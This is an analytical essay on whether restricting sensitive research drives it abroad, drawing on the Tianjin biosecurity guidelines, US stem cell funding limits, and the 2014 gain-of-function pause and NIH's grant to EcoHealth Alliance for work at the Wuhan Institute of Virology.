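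The best-known norm to begin in China is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles meant to help scientists and institutions prevent the misuse of biology. The guidelines began as a model code of conduct, which scholars at Tianjin University drafted and China and Pakistan submitted to a 2016 conference on the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2021 the university rewrote the code with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research group, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. The partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* says the three organizations worked closely with both the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry.

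They finished the text in July 2021, after taking advice from scientists in more than 20 countries. The South China Morning Post reported that a senior Chinese diplomat presented it in Geneva while the two governments were arguing about the origins of Covid-19. China also sent it to the UN secretary-general that September (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2021).

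This history counts against the idea that good rules must come from democracies. Americans improved a Chinese proposal, and China then promoted the joint version as its own diplomatic achievement. Each side could claim some credit, which probably made agreement easier. But the Tianjin guidelines are voluntary and do not provide for inspections, and governments give up very little by accepting them, as with the 14-day limit in 2003. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* presents them as a basis for institutions to write or improve their own codes.

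Democracies may have a greater advantage in showing that they follow a rule than in writing it. The HFEA publishes a list of the embryo research it licenses and consults the public before it changes its policies. Journalists can investigate a laboratory, and courts can hear complaints against the regulator. China has had little public discussion to draw on. Peng and colleagues found only 135 contributions on the 14-day rule in Chinese media and social networks in the twelve weeks after the ISSCR's 2021 change, and 15 of them opposed extending it.

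### Influence with and without the research

People who want leading democracies to set the rules and people who want restrictions at home both hope to influence what other countries do. They disagree about whether a country has to do the research itself to have that influence.

A democracy's influence on foreign laboratories counts in favour of permitting sensitive research at home only to the extent that it exceeds the influence the country could have under a ban. Suppose, using invented numbers, that foreign laboratories carry out ten units of research, each with a risk of 2, for a total of 20. A democracy does one further unit at home with a risk of 1, and its example persuades the foreign laboratories to reduce their risk by 10 percent. This removes 2 units of risk abroad and adds 1 at home, so total risk falls. But suppose the country could have banned the work and still achieved an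 8 percent reduction by funding safer research and pressing for common standards. Doing the research then removes only a further 0.4 units abroad while adding 1 at home, so total risk is higher than under the ban.

Asilomar partly supports the view that researchers have more say in the rules. Weissmann and the Swedish virologist Lennart Philipson, who both planned to use recombinant DNA, pressed EMBO to take up the question in 1974. People who do an experiment know which precautions are practical, so other scientists may take their advice more seriously.

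The 14-day limit on embryo research shows that a country can influence rules abroad without doing the experiments it forbids. When Britain adopted the limit, nobody in the world could grow an embryo for that long. British influence seems to have come from a careful public inquiry, a clear law and the country's reputation in fertility medicine. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born there in 1978.

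A country may therefore need to be good at a field but not to do its most dangerous experiments. The United States can stop making pathogens more harmful and still fund vaccines, publish leading journals and train foreign microbiologists. Germany gave up more when it banned research on human embryos altogether, since it has fewer scientists with direct experience of that work. The difficult cases arise when regulators need results from the dangerous experiments to write sensible precautions. With mirror bacteria, at least, no country can claim authority from experience, because none has made them.

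## Whether restricted research moves: the evidence from stem cells

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal money for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed, so scientists could not use it to make or study new ones. The limit lasted until March 2009, but research with private or state money stayed legal throughout. Many people expected the research, and perhaps the researchers, to leave the country. Stem cell scientists published openly in hundreds of journals, so this prediction is easier to check than most.

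Bush's policy was milder than its reputation. NIH had invited grant applications in August 2000, under President Clinton, but cancelled the meeting to review them after Bush took office. The first federal grants for this research therefore came under Bush's policy, and they amounted to about $24 million in 2005, according to *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012). Scientists were disappointed because Clinton's guidelines would also have let them study new lines that others had made with private money. Bush had said that more than 60 lines would qualify, but five years later *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) counted only 21. All had grown on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments.

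### Who published the research

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) made the broadest count, in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They collected 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and compared them with papers in two fields that the policy did not restrict, research on all other stem cells and RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered RNA interference in 1998, the year of the first human embryonic stem cell line. The team recorded where each author worked and classed 34 foreign countries as permissive and 10 as restrictive. Most of the restrictive countries made embryonic stem cell research illegal.

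| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29–31% | 34% |
| Restrictive countries | 11% | 27–28% | 25% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 41–43% | 37% |

(The ranges for other stem cells depend on whether the count starts in 1980 or 1999.)

Over the whole period, the American share of embryonic stem cell papers was about what you would expect from its share in the other two fields. Restrictive countries had less than half their usual share. Germany produced 4 percent of the embryonic stem cell papers but 7 or 8 percent of those in the other fields, and Italy's share was also unusually low. *Countries’ Biomedical Publications and Attraction Scores*, which measured how much each country concentrated on particular subjects, also gave Germany and Italy very low scores for embryonic stem cell research.

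The result holds whether Japan is counted as restrictive, as Vakili and colleagues count it, or as permissive, as other researchers do. With Japan counted as permissive, the restrictive countries' share is 7 percent, still well below their 15 to 19 percent in the other fields.

One reason the United States did better than Germany is that American scientists could look for other funders. States provided $250 million for the research in 2007 alone. Vakili and colleagues found that output followed similar trends in different groups of states until about 2007, then rose in the five states that had begun funding early, including California and Massachusetts, and fell in the states that never funded the research. California eventually accounted for 30 percent of American papers. Work that moved from Ohio to California would have been a loss to Ohio, but it was still done openly and in the United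 States.

### Why shares cannot show where the work went

The permissive countries' large share of publications may not mean that research moved to them. If German laboratories publish less, every other country's share rises, even if nobody else does more experiments.

The table below uses invented numbers of papers to show how misleading this can be. Its baseline is a world without restrictions that resembles the comparison fields.

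| | No restrictions | Restrictions, and all the stopped work moves | Restrictions, and none of it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 papers | 34 papers (34%) | 25 papers (34%) |
| Restrictive countries | 26 papers | 11 papers (11%) | 8 papers (11%) |
| Permissive countries | 40 papers | 55 papers (55%) | 40 papers (55%) |
| World | 100 papers | 100 papers | 73 papers |

In the middle column, restrictive countries lose 15 papers and permissive countries gain 15, so the displacement rate is 100 percent. In the last column, the United States loses 9 papers, restrictive countries lose 18, and permissive countries gain none, so the rate is zero. Both columns give the same shares, which almost exactly match the ones Vakili and colleagues found. Their results could therefore mean either that all the stopped work moved or that it disappeared. In the second case, the American policy did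 considerable damage that does not show up in the American share.

Falling shares can also mislead, because a pioneer normally loses ground as others learn its methods. *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006) warned that the United States was falling behind, based on papers published up to 2004. But the American share of research on induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells, fell from 67 percent in 2008 to 49 percent in 2011, even though hardly any rules restricted that work. Löser, Kobold and colleagues, who reported this decline in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2012), thought the early American discoveries had made the subject popular everywhere.

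### The shortfall after 2001

A twelve-year total can also hide a slow start. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after the first cell line was derived. Publication increased sharply after 2003, first in permissive countries and only later in the United States.

Furman and colleagues studied these early years using difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in an unaffected group, assuming that the two would otherwise have followed similar paths. They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, from a list NIH drew up in June 2001, and 51 on RNA interference. They then counted how often other papers cited these papers, up to 2007. Scientists usually cite the work they build on, so these citations roughly measure follow-on research.

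Suppose each set of papers received 50 American and 50 foreign citations a year before the policy. Afterwards, the RNA interference papers receive 180 American and 200 foreign citations a year. Their American citations have fallen from 100 to 90 percent of the foreign number, as one would expect when a field spreads to more countries. The stem cell papers receive 90 American and 150 foreign citations. Had they followed the same pattern as the RNA interference papers, they would have received 135 American citations, which is 90 percent of 150. The estimated shortfall is therefore 45 citations, or one third of the expected number, even though American stem cell research grew.

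Furman and colleagues found a larger shortfall. American follow-on research was about 51 percent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 percent below in 2002 and 2003, but only 29 percent below from 2004 to 2007. In 2007, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The 2001 figure is odd because Bush announced the policy in August, and research takes six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged scientists. If so, some of the damage came from not knowing what the rules would be, and a clearer policy might have avoided it.

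Stem cell research output at the top 25 American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then returned almost to the expected level, while other American institutions never fully caught up. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It could also afford the separate laboratories required for work on newer stem cell lines, which a poorer university might not have been able to do. State money cannot explain the start of the recovery, because no state awarded grants until New Jersey did in December 2005.

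Löser and colleagues doubt that there was much of a decline. They counted only papers that reported original experiments with embryonic stem cells, and found that American groups produced 41 percent of these papers from 2002 to 2006 and 42 percent from 2007 to 2011. In 2003, the worst year by Furman's method, the American share was 45 percent by their count, though that was 14 papers out of 31. They also object to the comparison with RNA interference, which any competent molecular biology laboratory could take up quickly, whereas embryonic stem cells were scarce and difficult to keep alive. Before 2001 only a few groups had the necessary skills, several of them in Israel, Australia, Singapore and Britain, so American laboratories might have been slow to start even with full federal support.

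Furman's own results give this objection some support. Compared with other stem cell research, the shortfall was much smaller and was clear only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues distrust that comparison because scientists who could not work on embryonic cells might have switched to other stem cells. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison field, making the shortfall look bigger, not smaller.

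A steady share also doesn't prove that the policy did no harm, because the American share might have risen without it. Together, the two studies make it likely that the policy caused a delay of two or three years, but unlikely that it caused a lasting American decline.

Neither study shows whether foreign laboratories took up work that American ones dropped. In the invented example, the estimate of 45 missing American citations is correct only if the policy had no effect abroad. If the policy caused 20 of the 150 foreign citations, there would have been 130 without it. The expected American number would then have been 117, and the true American loss would be 27. The displacement rate would be 20 out of 27, or 74 percent, instead of zero, even though the observed citation counts would be the same.

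One of Furman's estimates provides indirect evidence on this. After 2001, embryonic stem cell research as a whole did not grow significantly faster or slower than RNA interference research. Because the equation has a separate term for American papers, this estimate mainly describes foreign ones, and it shows no sign of a surge abroad. But with only 16 core papers on stem cells, the analysis could easily have missed a modest surge.

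### Making new cell lines

The policy was strictest about deriving new lines, so any displacement should be clearest there. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by subject and classed 94 of them as work on derivation. The American share of these fell from about a quarter before 2002 to 14 percent from 2002 to 2005, while the shares of China, Britain and South Korea rose. Over the same period, the American share of work on how the cells develop into other types rose from 25 to 32 percent. Scientists could still do that work with approved lines and federal money.

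Opponents of bans would predict this pattern, but it rests on very few papers. American scientists contributed to two derivation papers in the first period and five in the second, so their output more than doubled while their share nearly halved. China's gain of 17 percentage points amounted to about six papers. From 2006 to 2008, with the federal limit still in force, Americans contributed to 30 derivation papers and their share rose to 27 percent, so any shift abroad did not last.

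Germany's record is more troubling for supporters of legal bans. Deriving a line was a crime there, yet Moon and Cho found that Germany contributed about as much to this category as permissive Sweden, because of international collaborations. Foreign partners may have done the part that German law forbade. But Moon and Cho identified the category with search terms such as "in vitro fertilization", so some of the papers may not have involved deriving a new line.

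### Whether the scientists left

Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, left for Britain in 2001. He cited political uncertainty, though he had decided to leave before Bush announced the policy. His departure convinced many people that others would follow.

Levine surveyed American stem cell scientists in the autumn of 2005, and biochemists and physiologists who did not use stem cells a few months later. Among heads of laboratories, 34 percent of the stem cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 percent of the others. Those in states with restrictive laws were the most likely to expect a move. In a related article, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), Levine found that heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their peers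 to have received a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad.

These are intentions and offers, and most people who consider leaving a job stay in it. Universities everywhere were also hiring in stem cells, a fashionable new subject, so stem cell researchers would probably have had more offers than the average physiologist under any policy. When Levine asked what would matter most in a decision to move, 37 percent of laboratory heads chose the quality of their future collaborators, and only 15 percent chose state funding for stem cell research.

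The addresses scientists give on their papers show who moved. In data from 1998 to 2008, embryonic stem cell scientists were slightly more likely to go abroad in 2003 than before, but the rise was too small to be conclusive and soon reversed. Money had a clearer effect within the United States. In November 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research. Among embryonic stem cell scientists elsewhere who moved to another city, the proportion who chose California rose from about 5 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2006, then fell to about 7 percent. Those already in California became less likely to leave. These figures may overstate the money's effect, since critics quoted in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* said California would probably have led the field without it.

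China drew few of these scientists. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that researchers preferred countries with permissive rules. But China appealed to American scientists in every biomedical field, not just stem cell research, and mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora. That suggests family and language mattered more than the rules on embryos.

### Partners and newcomers

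Research could still have moved abroad through foreign partners, even if few scientists emigrated. American stem cell scientists worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones. In the other fields, the ratio was 1.5. Vakili and colleagues suggest that the stem cell scientists used these partnerships as a hedge against the restrictions at home.

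A simpler explanation, however, is that permissive countries had more stem cell scientists to work with. They accounted for 54 percent of the embryonic stem cell papers and restrictive countries for 11 percent, a ratio of 4.9 to 1, compared with about 1.5 to 1 in the other fields. If Americans had chosen foreign partners at random, they would have worked with permissive countries about 4.9 times as often as with restrictive ones on embryonic stem cells. The actual figure was 3.9, which is lower than chance would predict, so it is not evidence that Americans sought out permissive countries. Germany, which was restrictive, was as common a partner as Britain, which was permissive.

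American researchers were already working with foreign scientists before the policy. By Moon and Cho's count, 10 of the 14 American papers from 1998 to 2001 had a foreign co-author, compared with about 40 percent afterwards. Thomson had long worked with an Israeli scientist. These partnerships seem to have protected the Americans in them. Furman and colleagues found that papers by Americans working with foreigners fell behind only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone did worse. But author lists do not show who did which experiment, or whether the foreign laboratory would have done it anyway.

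The best evidence that newcomers responded to American policy comes from Dominique McMahon's interviews in China, India and Brazil, cited by Vakili and colleagues. Several people in each country said that regenerative medicine was a good field to enter because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cells. Some opponents of restrictions on pathogen research fear that rivals would respond the same way.

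The publication figures only partly support the claim that restricted research moves elsewhere. Israel and Singapore each produced 4 percent of the embryonic stem cell papers but only 1 percent of those in the other fields, so they did specialise. Some of that specialisation predates the policy, since Israeli scientists were already among the pioneers. China, the country that opponents of bans name most often, had permissive rules but produced only 6 percent of the embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 11 percent of those on other stem cells over the same years and 13 percent of those on RNA interference. The number of countries publishing embryonic stem cell research rose from 23 in 2002–2006 to 35 in 2007–2011, but unrestricted fields also spread widely. Moon and Cho found papers on RNA interference from 43 countries.

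Emigration therefore looks like the least important of the three routes. Collaboration helped Americans to continue, mostly because they were already in the habit of collaborating before the policy. New entrants may have mattered more, but the only direct evidence that the policy encouraged them is what a few of them said.

### From stem cells to dangerous research

Much of the suppressed stem cell research found new funding and stayed in the United States. This fits poorly with Entine's prediction if he meant that most suppressed research leaves the country. But the outcome depended on conditions that pathogen research may not share.

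Patients and their families badly wanted stem cell treatments, so donors gave tens of millions of dollars and 59 percent of California's voters agreed to borrow $3 billion. Experiments that make a virus more dangerous have no similar public support. American scientists who lose federal money for them are less likely to find another funder at home than stem cell researchers were, so more of the work will stop. It is harder to say whether more of it will also move abroad, because private donors and voters there have no greater reason to pay for it. A foreign government might fund the work because it wanted the results for its own purposes, but the stem cell case offers no example of this.

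The American policy also barred only funding, so the evidence on legal bans comes from the restrictive countries, where much less research took place than their strength in related fields would suggest. This is good evidence that legal bans reduce research at home, but because of the problem with shares, it doesn't show how much of that research reappeared elsewhere.

Even if pathogen research moved abroad at the same rate as stem cell research, the consequences would differ because they also depend on the risk ratio. Stem cells were no more dangerous in a laboratory in Cambridge or Toronto than in one in Boston. Vakili and colleagues graded countries by what they allowed, not by how well they supervised it, and a permissive country could still be careful. Britain, the second-largest producer, licensed embryo research project by project. The main warning comes from South Korea, where Hwang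 Woo-suk's celebrated claim to have made cell lines matched to individual patients turned out to be fraudulent. The fraud misled other scientists, but equally poor supervision of a pathogen laboratory could lead to an epidemic.

Because all these studies count publications, they also miss anyone who stopped publishing. Levine has argued that some American stem cell scientists moved to companies, where they had less incentive to publish. Publication counts would also miss secret work on pathogens.

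American stem cell scientists also had reason to think the limit would not last. Congress passed a bill to relax it in 2006, which Bush vetoed, and Obama lifted the limit in 2009. A scientist who expects the rules to change in a few years may prefer to wait, or to work on approved cell lines, rather than move a family and a laboratory abroad. The 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research is meant to be permanent, so committed scientists have more reason to leave, and others have more reason to change subject.

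Scientists can change subject more easily when they have a substitute. In January 2026, NIH (2026) asked scientists which research still needed embryonic stem cells now that other methods had improved, including induced pluripotent cells, which are made by reprogramming adult cells. It stopped approving new embryonic lines for its registry while it considered the answers. In April, FASEB, the federation of biology societies, asked NIH to lift the pause (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). Scientists who lose access to new lines today can often use induced pluripotent cells instead, which nobody could do in 2001. For pathogens, the pressure to move will likewise depend on how many of the same questions scientists can answer with safer experiments.

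## Whether US limits on pathogen research sent it to Wuhan

President Obama halted funding for risky virus experiments in 2014, when Anthony Fauci ran the part of NIH that funds research on infectious diseases. In March 2023, two years before he became US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said in an interview reported by ThePrint that after the halt Fauci "moved his stuff offshore to Wuhan". Kennedy repeated the claim in office, according to TheBlaze's *RFK Jr. exposes Fauci's gain-of-function treachery as Trump slams brakes on bioweapons*. If he is right, a US restriction pushed coronavirus research into the city where Covid-19 first appeared.

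The stem cell studies had to infer movement from thousands of papers, but this case depends mainly on one grant, and the government has published most of the dates.

### The two halts

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers from several countries voluntarily agreed to stop studying how bird flu might come to spread between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. The signatories included Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, and Chen Hualan of the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China.

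The White House imposed the second halt on 17 October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories involving anthrax, smallpox and bird flu. It paused new federal funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza or the deadly coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Scientists could still study viruses as they occur in nature, and officials could exempt urgent work. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such projects individually.

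According to Gounder, NIH sent 18 letters to 14 universities telling them to stop the research. Kennedy's statement that Fauci had 18 experiments under way seems to come from these letters. If Fauci had moved those experiments, at least one of the university projects should have reappeared in Wuhan, and nobody has identified one. The Congressional Research Service could not establish which of 36 initial projects had stopped, so nobody can calculate what share of the stopped work moved elsewhere.

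The pause was also a bar on federal funding, and it applied whether the money was spent in Wisconsin or Wuhan. Nobody could avoid it by sending the same grant abroad, unless officials enforced it less strictly there.

### When the money reached Wuhan

On 27 May 2014, NIH awarded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied diseases spreading from wildlife, a grant to assess the risk of bat coronaviruses infecting people. The award notice already listed the Wuhan Institute of Virology as a partner, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024). *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by HHS's Office of Inspector General, found that EcoHealth's first agreement to pass money to the institute covered the year from 1 June 2014. The arrangement was therefore more than four months old when the pause began. Some accounts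 get this order wrong. For example, Globeistan's *Why US outsourced bat virus research to Wuhan* says that Fauci approved the project in 2015, after the pause.

An NIH letter published by Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative legal group, gives the amounts that NIH awarded for the Wuhan institute's work:

| Grant year, starting in June | Award for the Wuhan institute | Status of the pause |
|---|---|---|
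| 2014–15 | $133,595 | Began in the fifth month |
| 2015–16 | $139,015 | In force |
| 2016–17 | $159,122 | In force |
| 2017–18 | $159,122 | Ended in December 2017 |
| 2018–19 | $159,122 | Over |

The payments rose by 4 percent in the second year and 14 percent in the third, then stayed the same. If the pause had sent work to Wuhan, they should have jumped soon after October 2014. The awards total about $750,000, although the auditors counted only $598,611 in agreements with the institute. Either sum is small for five years of laboratory work.

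The partnership began before the grant. PREDICT, an American foreign aid programme that looked for new animal viruses, had supported bat research involving the Wuhan institute for several years through EcoHealth. The scientists worked in China because the closest known relatives of the 2002 SARS virus live in horseshoe bats in the south of the country, and collecting samples took local permits and repeated visits to caves. Shi Zhengli, who led the Wuhan work, had helped to trace SARS to those bats. The US government also had a reason to fund research abroad, since a strategy the Bush administration published in 2005 called for containing outbreaks before they reached American soil.

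Believers in displacement can answer that the kind of work changed even if the amount of funding did not. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers microbiologist, told a Senate committee that scientists in Wuhan began searching for new bat viruses in 2013 but did not begin gain-of-function experiments until 2015 (Ebright (2024) dates the experiments to 2015 to 2019). The institute made two hybrid bat coronaviruses in September 2015, eleven months after the pause began, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

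That order of events is consistent with the pause having moved the work to Wuhan, but two other facts count against this explanation. First, the grant's public summary, written before the pause, included plans for laboratory tests of whether bat coronaviruses could infect new species. Second, the most similar American experiment went ahead. Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina received one of NIH's letters in October 2014 and had to suspend some of its SARS and MERS work until officials granted exemptions, as NPR reported at the time. But NIH let the laboratory continue its study of a hybrid coronavirus, which used a genetic sequence that Shi had supplied, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the risky bat-virus engineering that links America to Wuhan* (2021). Baric's team published that study in 2015, so the Wuhan hybrids did not replace an American experiment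 that the pause had stopped.

### Why NIH decided that the pause did not apply

The pause nearly stopped the Wuhan experiments. In May 2016, EcoHealth disclosed the two hybrid viruses to NIH in a progress report and proposed making more, including some related to MERS. On 28 May, NIH warned that the work might fall under the pause and asked EcoHealth to explain why it should not. EcoHealth replied on 8 June that the new viruses were very unlikely to cause disease and promised to stop if any of them grew unusually well. On 7 July, NIH ruled that the pause did not apply.

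Under the pause, the decision depended on whether officials could reasonably expect the experiments to make SARS or MERS more harmful or more transmissible. EcoHealth argued that its hybrids were "SARS-like" viruses, not SARS, and that the main bat virus behind them had never been shown to infect people. NIH accepted this on the condition that EcoHealth stop the experiments and report the result if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus.

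U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of this research, obtained the officials' emails through a lawsuit. A programme officer had asked more than a dozen colleagues whether they had concerns, and most replied in a sentence or two that they had none. Irene Glowinski, a deputy director in Fauci's institute, also agreed, and the next day she asked, "Is any of our money going to China". The programme officer told her that most of the grant was, although the Wuhan institute and Wuhan University together received only about a fifth of the grant in subawards, the agreements by which a grant holder pays its partners.

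If NIH had deliberately moved this research to China to avoid the pause, Glowinski would probably have known where the money was going. Her question does suggest that officials reviewed the project carelessly. She then asked whether anyone had checked the Wuhan laboratory's safety, and her colleagues reassured her without arranging an inspection.

Scientists still disagree about whether NIH made the right decision. NIH (2021) told Senator Charles Grassley that it had never approved a grant for research that would make coronaviruses more transmissible or lethal to people. In *What's going on with EcoHealth Alliance, the NIH and coronavirus research?*, Kim (2021) asked virologists about the experiments. Imperiale thought they were within the bounds of normal virology, while Ebright said they epitomised gain-of-function research. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said elsewhere that he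 would have advised NIH not to fund them.

If Ebright is right, NIH failed to enforce the pause on work that was already under way in Wuhan. That differs from Kennedy's account, in which the pause drove the work abroad.

### What the auditors and Congress found

The inspector general's audit, published in January 2023, found serious failures in how NIH supervised EcoHealth and in how EcoHealth supervised its partners. The inspector general did not judge whether the research counted as gain-of-function.

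The most serious problem concerned the tenfold limit. EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due in September 2019, but NIH did not ask for it until July 2021 and received it that August. NIH then concluded that one hybrid virus had probably exceeded the limit. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, wrote in a letter that mice infected with the hybrid had become sicker than those infected with the original bat virus. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the same experiment in April 2018. NIH's experts thought the two reports more likely described different experiments, but could not be sure without the laboratory's records.

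NIH also made mistakes. HHS acknowledged that NIH had accidentally left the limit out of the 2017 award notice. The HHS Office of Inspector General also found that nobody had told EcoHealth exactly how, or how quickly, to report a result that exceeded the limit. For more than five years, EcoHealth failed to file legally required public reports on its payments to partners, and NIH did not notice. During those years, it would have been hard to tell from the federal spending database that American money was going to Wuhan.

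American grant rules made EcoHealth responsible for monitoring the Wuhan institute, while NIH monitored EcoHealth. The institute cooperated for several years but stopped after the Covid-19 outbreak. In November 2021 and January 2022, NIH asked EcoHealth for the institute's original laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth had no copies and forwarded the requests to Wuhan, but NIH never received the notebooks. EcoHealth's agreement with the institute lacked a clause, required by federal rules, that would have given EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. NIH had ordered EcoHealth to stop paying the institute in April 2020, and it formally ended the institute's part of the grant in August 2022.

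In May 2024, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *An Evaluation of the Evidence Surrounding EcoHealth Alliance, Inc.'s Research Activities* criticised the government for funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan without proper oversight. It recommended barring EcoHealth from federal funding. The health department suspended EcoHealth two weeks later and then barred it for five years. The subcommittee went further than the auditors by calling the experiments gain-of-function research. An opening statement at the subcommittee's hearing with Tabak made the more useful point that supervision matters however gain-of-function research is defined.

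Wuhan was an extreme case of a wider problem. NIH gave about $257 million to 224 foreign organisations in the 2022 financial year. *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required*, a separate audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that NIH had not received about three quarters of the audit reports due from foreign grant recipients. These reports mostly cover finances, so a missing one does not mean that a laboratory was unsafe. In May 2025, NIH stopped allowing American grant holders to pass money to foreign partners. Since September 2025, each foreign partner has had its own award and reported its spending directly to NIH.

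### How safe the Wuhan work was

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 2 is for germs of moderate risk, and many hospital laboratories use it. Level 3 is for germs that may spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, and it requires much stricter containment.

EcoHealth's grant application said that the Wuhan institute had an accredited level 3 laboratory, and the NIH officials who reviewed the experiments in 2016 assumed that the scientists would use it. But according to U.S. Right to Know, papers that the Wuhan scientists published in 2016 and 2017 show that they handled some live SARS-like viruses at level 2. Baric, who had worked with Shi, told MIT Technology Review that nobody should study such viruses at level 2, because they can grow in human cells. His team worked at level 3. Shi said that she had followed Chinese rules, which she described as similar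 to American ones.

No American agency has ever inspected the laboratory. In 2020, NIH asked EcoHealth to arrange a visit by outside inspectors, but the visit never took place. The health department later called it "undisputed" that the institute had probably broken NIH's safety rules, partly because the institute had not supplied any records to show otherwise.

Similar viruses were handled under stricter containment in North Carolina than in Wuhan, so the work was probably riskier in Wuhan, though nobody can say by how much. This is the best evidence so far that research can be riskier in its new location, but it counts against the pause only if the pause moved some work to Wuhan.

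### Displacement, an older partnership or weak oversight

If the pause had pushed research to Wuhan, it should have left some trace, such as a stopped American project that restarted there, a scientist who moved there, or a sharp rise in payments after October 2014. The public record contains none of these, and those who say the pause displaced research have not produced an example. The evidence can't rule out displacement completely, because Chinese agencies could have paid for extra work that does not appear in American accounts.

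The older partnership explains much more, including why EcoHealth chose Wuhan, why the payments began before the pause, and why they hardly changed during it. It does not explain why NIH took two years to notice a missing report.

Weak oversight does explain that, and it suggests a different policy than displacement would. If the pause had driven research to Wuhan, that would be a reason to avoid such pauses, but poor supervision of American money would be a reason to supervise it properly or stop sending it, as the July 2026 policy does for countries of concern.

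Applying the pause to Wuhan in 2016 might even have reduced the work there. The institute would have lost about $159,000 a year, perhaps enough to end some experiments. It might equally have replaced the money from Chinese sources, and NIH would then have lost the few reports it was receiving. The case is therefore only limited evidence that restricting American funds will reduce dangerous research abroad.

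Displacement is more plausible in a later case. In 2018, EcoHealth, the Wuhan institute, Baric's university and others asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund a project that included altering bat coronaviruses. DARPA refused, partly because the proposal did not assess the risks of gain-of-function research. If the Wuhan institute had then done the work with Chinese money, the American refusal would have displaced it. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Kim notes that the most disputed experiment was to take place in North Carolina. The pause could not have caused such a move, because it had ended by 2018.

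### What the bird flu laboratories did

Bird flu research is a better test than coronavirus research of whether the pause moved work abroad, because the pause clearly covered some of the best-known bird flu experiments. Kawaoka already had a laboratory in Tokyo, so he could have moved his experiments to Japan without emigrating. Fouchier worked outside the United States from the start, but he was still subject to some American rules because NIH had helped pay for his 2012 study. When American officials began approving such experiments again after the pause, Kawaoka was still working in Wisconsin and Fouchier in Rotterdam.

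The Harbin group comes closest to the rival that opponents of bans worry about. In May 2013, four months after the voluntary halt ended, Chen's team published its own study, which found that bird flu could come to spread between mammals. But Chen had signed the 2012 letter, so the halt had applied to her as well as to the Americans. China also had its own reasons to do this research. A new strain of bird flu was infecting people there that spring, and it killed about 600 of them by 2017, according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*. No one appears to have compared the Chinese, Dutch and Japanese groups' projects, including unpublished ones, before and during the 2014 pause, as a complete test would require.

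Troy Sutton, an American researcher, had just finished a set of bird flu studies at the University of Maryland when the pause began. He told his wife that it might be time to give up academic research, according to NZ Herald. He was thinking of leaving the field rather than moving to another country. He stayed, and by 2018 he was at Pennsylvania State University, proposing a new study of the strain that had spread in China.

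Baric told Undark that restrictions could push virology into countries with looser rules. He was concerned about newer oversight proposals, which could affect many more projects than the pause did. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, said that some colleagues had already had to stop work for up to six months while reviewers assessed the risk. Delays like these might discourage graduate students from entering the field, but that would reduce the number of American virologists before it increased the number abroad.

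### The dispute over the origin of Covid-19

Officials disagree about where the pandemic came from. The White House has blamed a laboratory leak in Wuhan since April 2025, and the CIA also leans towards a leak, with low confidence. Advisers to the World Health Organization said in June 2025 that the available evidence suggested an animal origin, but that China had not supplied the data needed to rule out a leak. In a 2020 assessment that the US government declassified in June 2026, Lawrence Livermore, an American national laboratory, gave equal weight to natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus and the escape of an altered one.

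Gigi Gronvall sets out the case that COVID-19 came from animals in Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* (2025). Many of the first known patients had links to a live animal market more than ten miles from the laboratory, and two versions of the virus were circulating among early cases, which suggests that it spread from animals to people more than once. Those who suspect a leak point to the risky research in the same city and to the institute's refusal to share its records. Some American records are also still secret, and a retired CIA officer disputes the intelligence director's claim that the government cannot release any more of them (Kamb, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, 2026).

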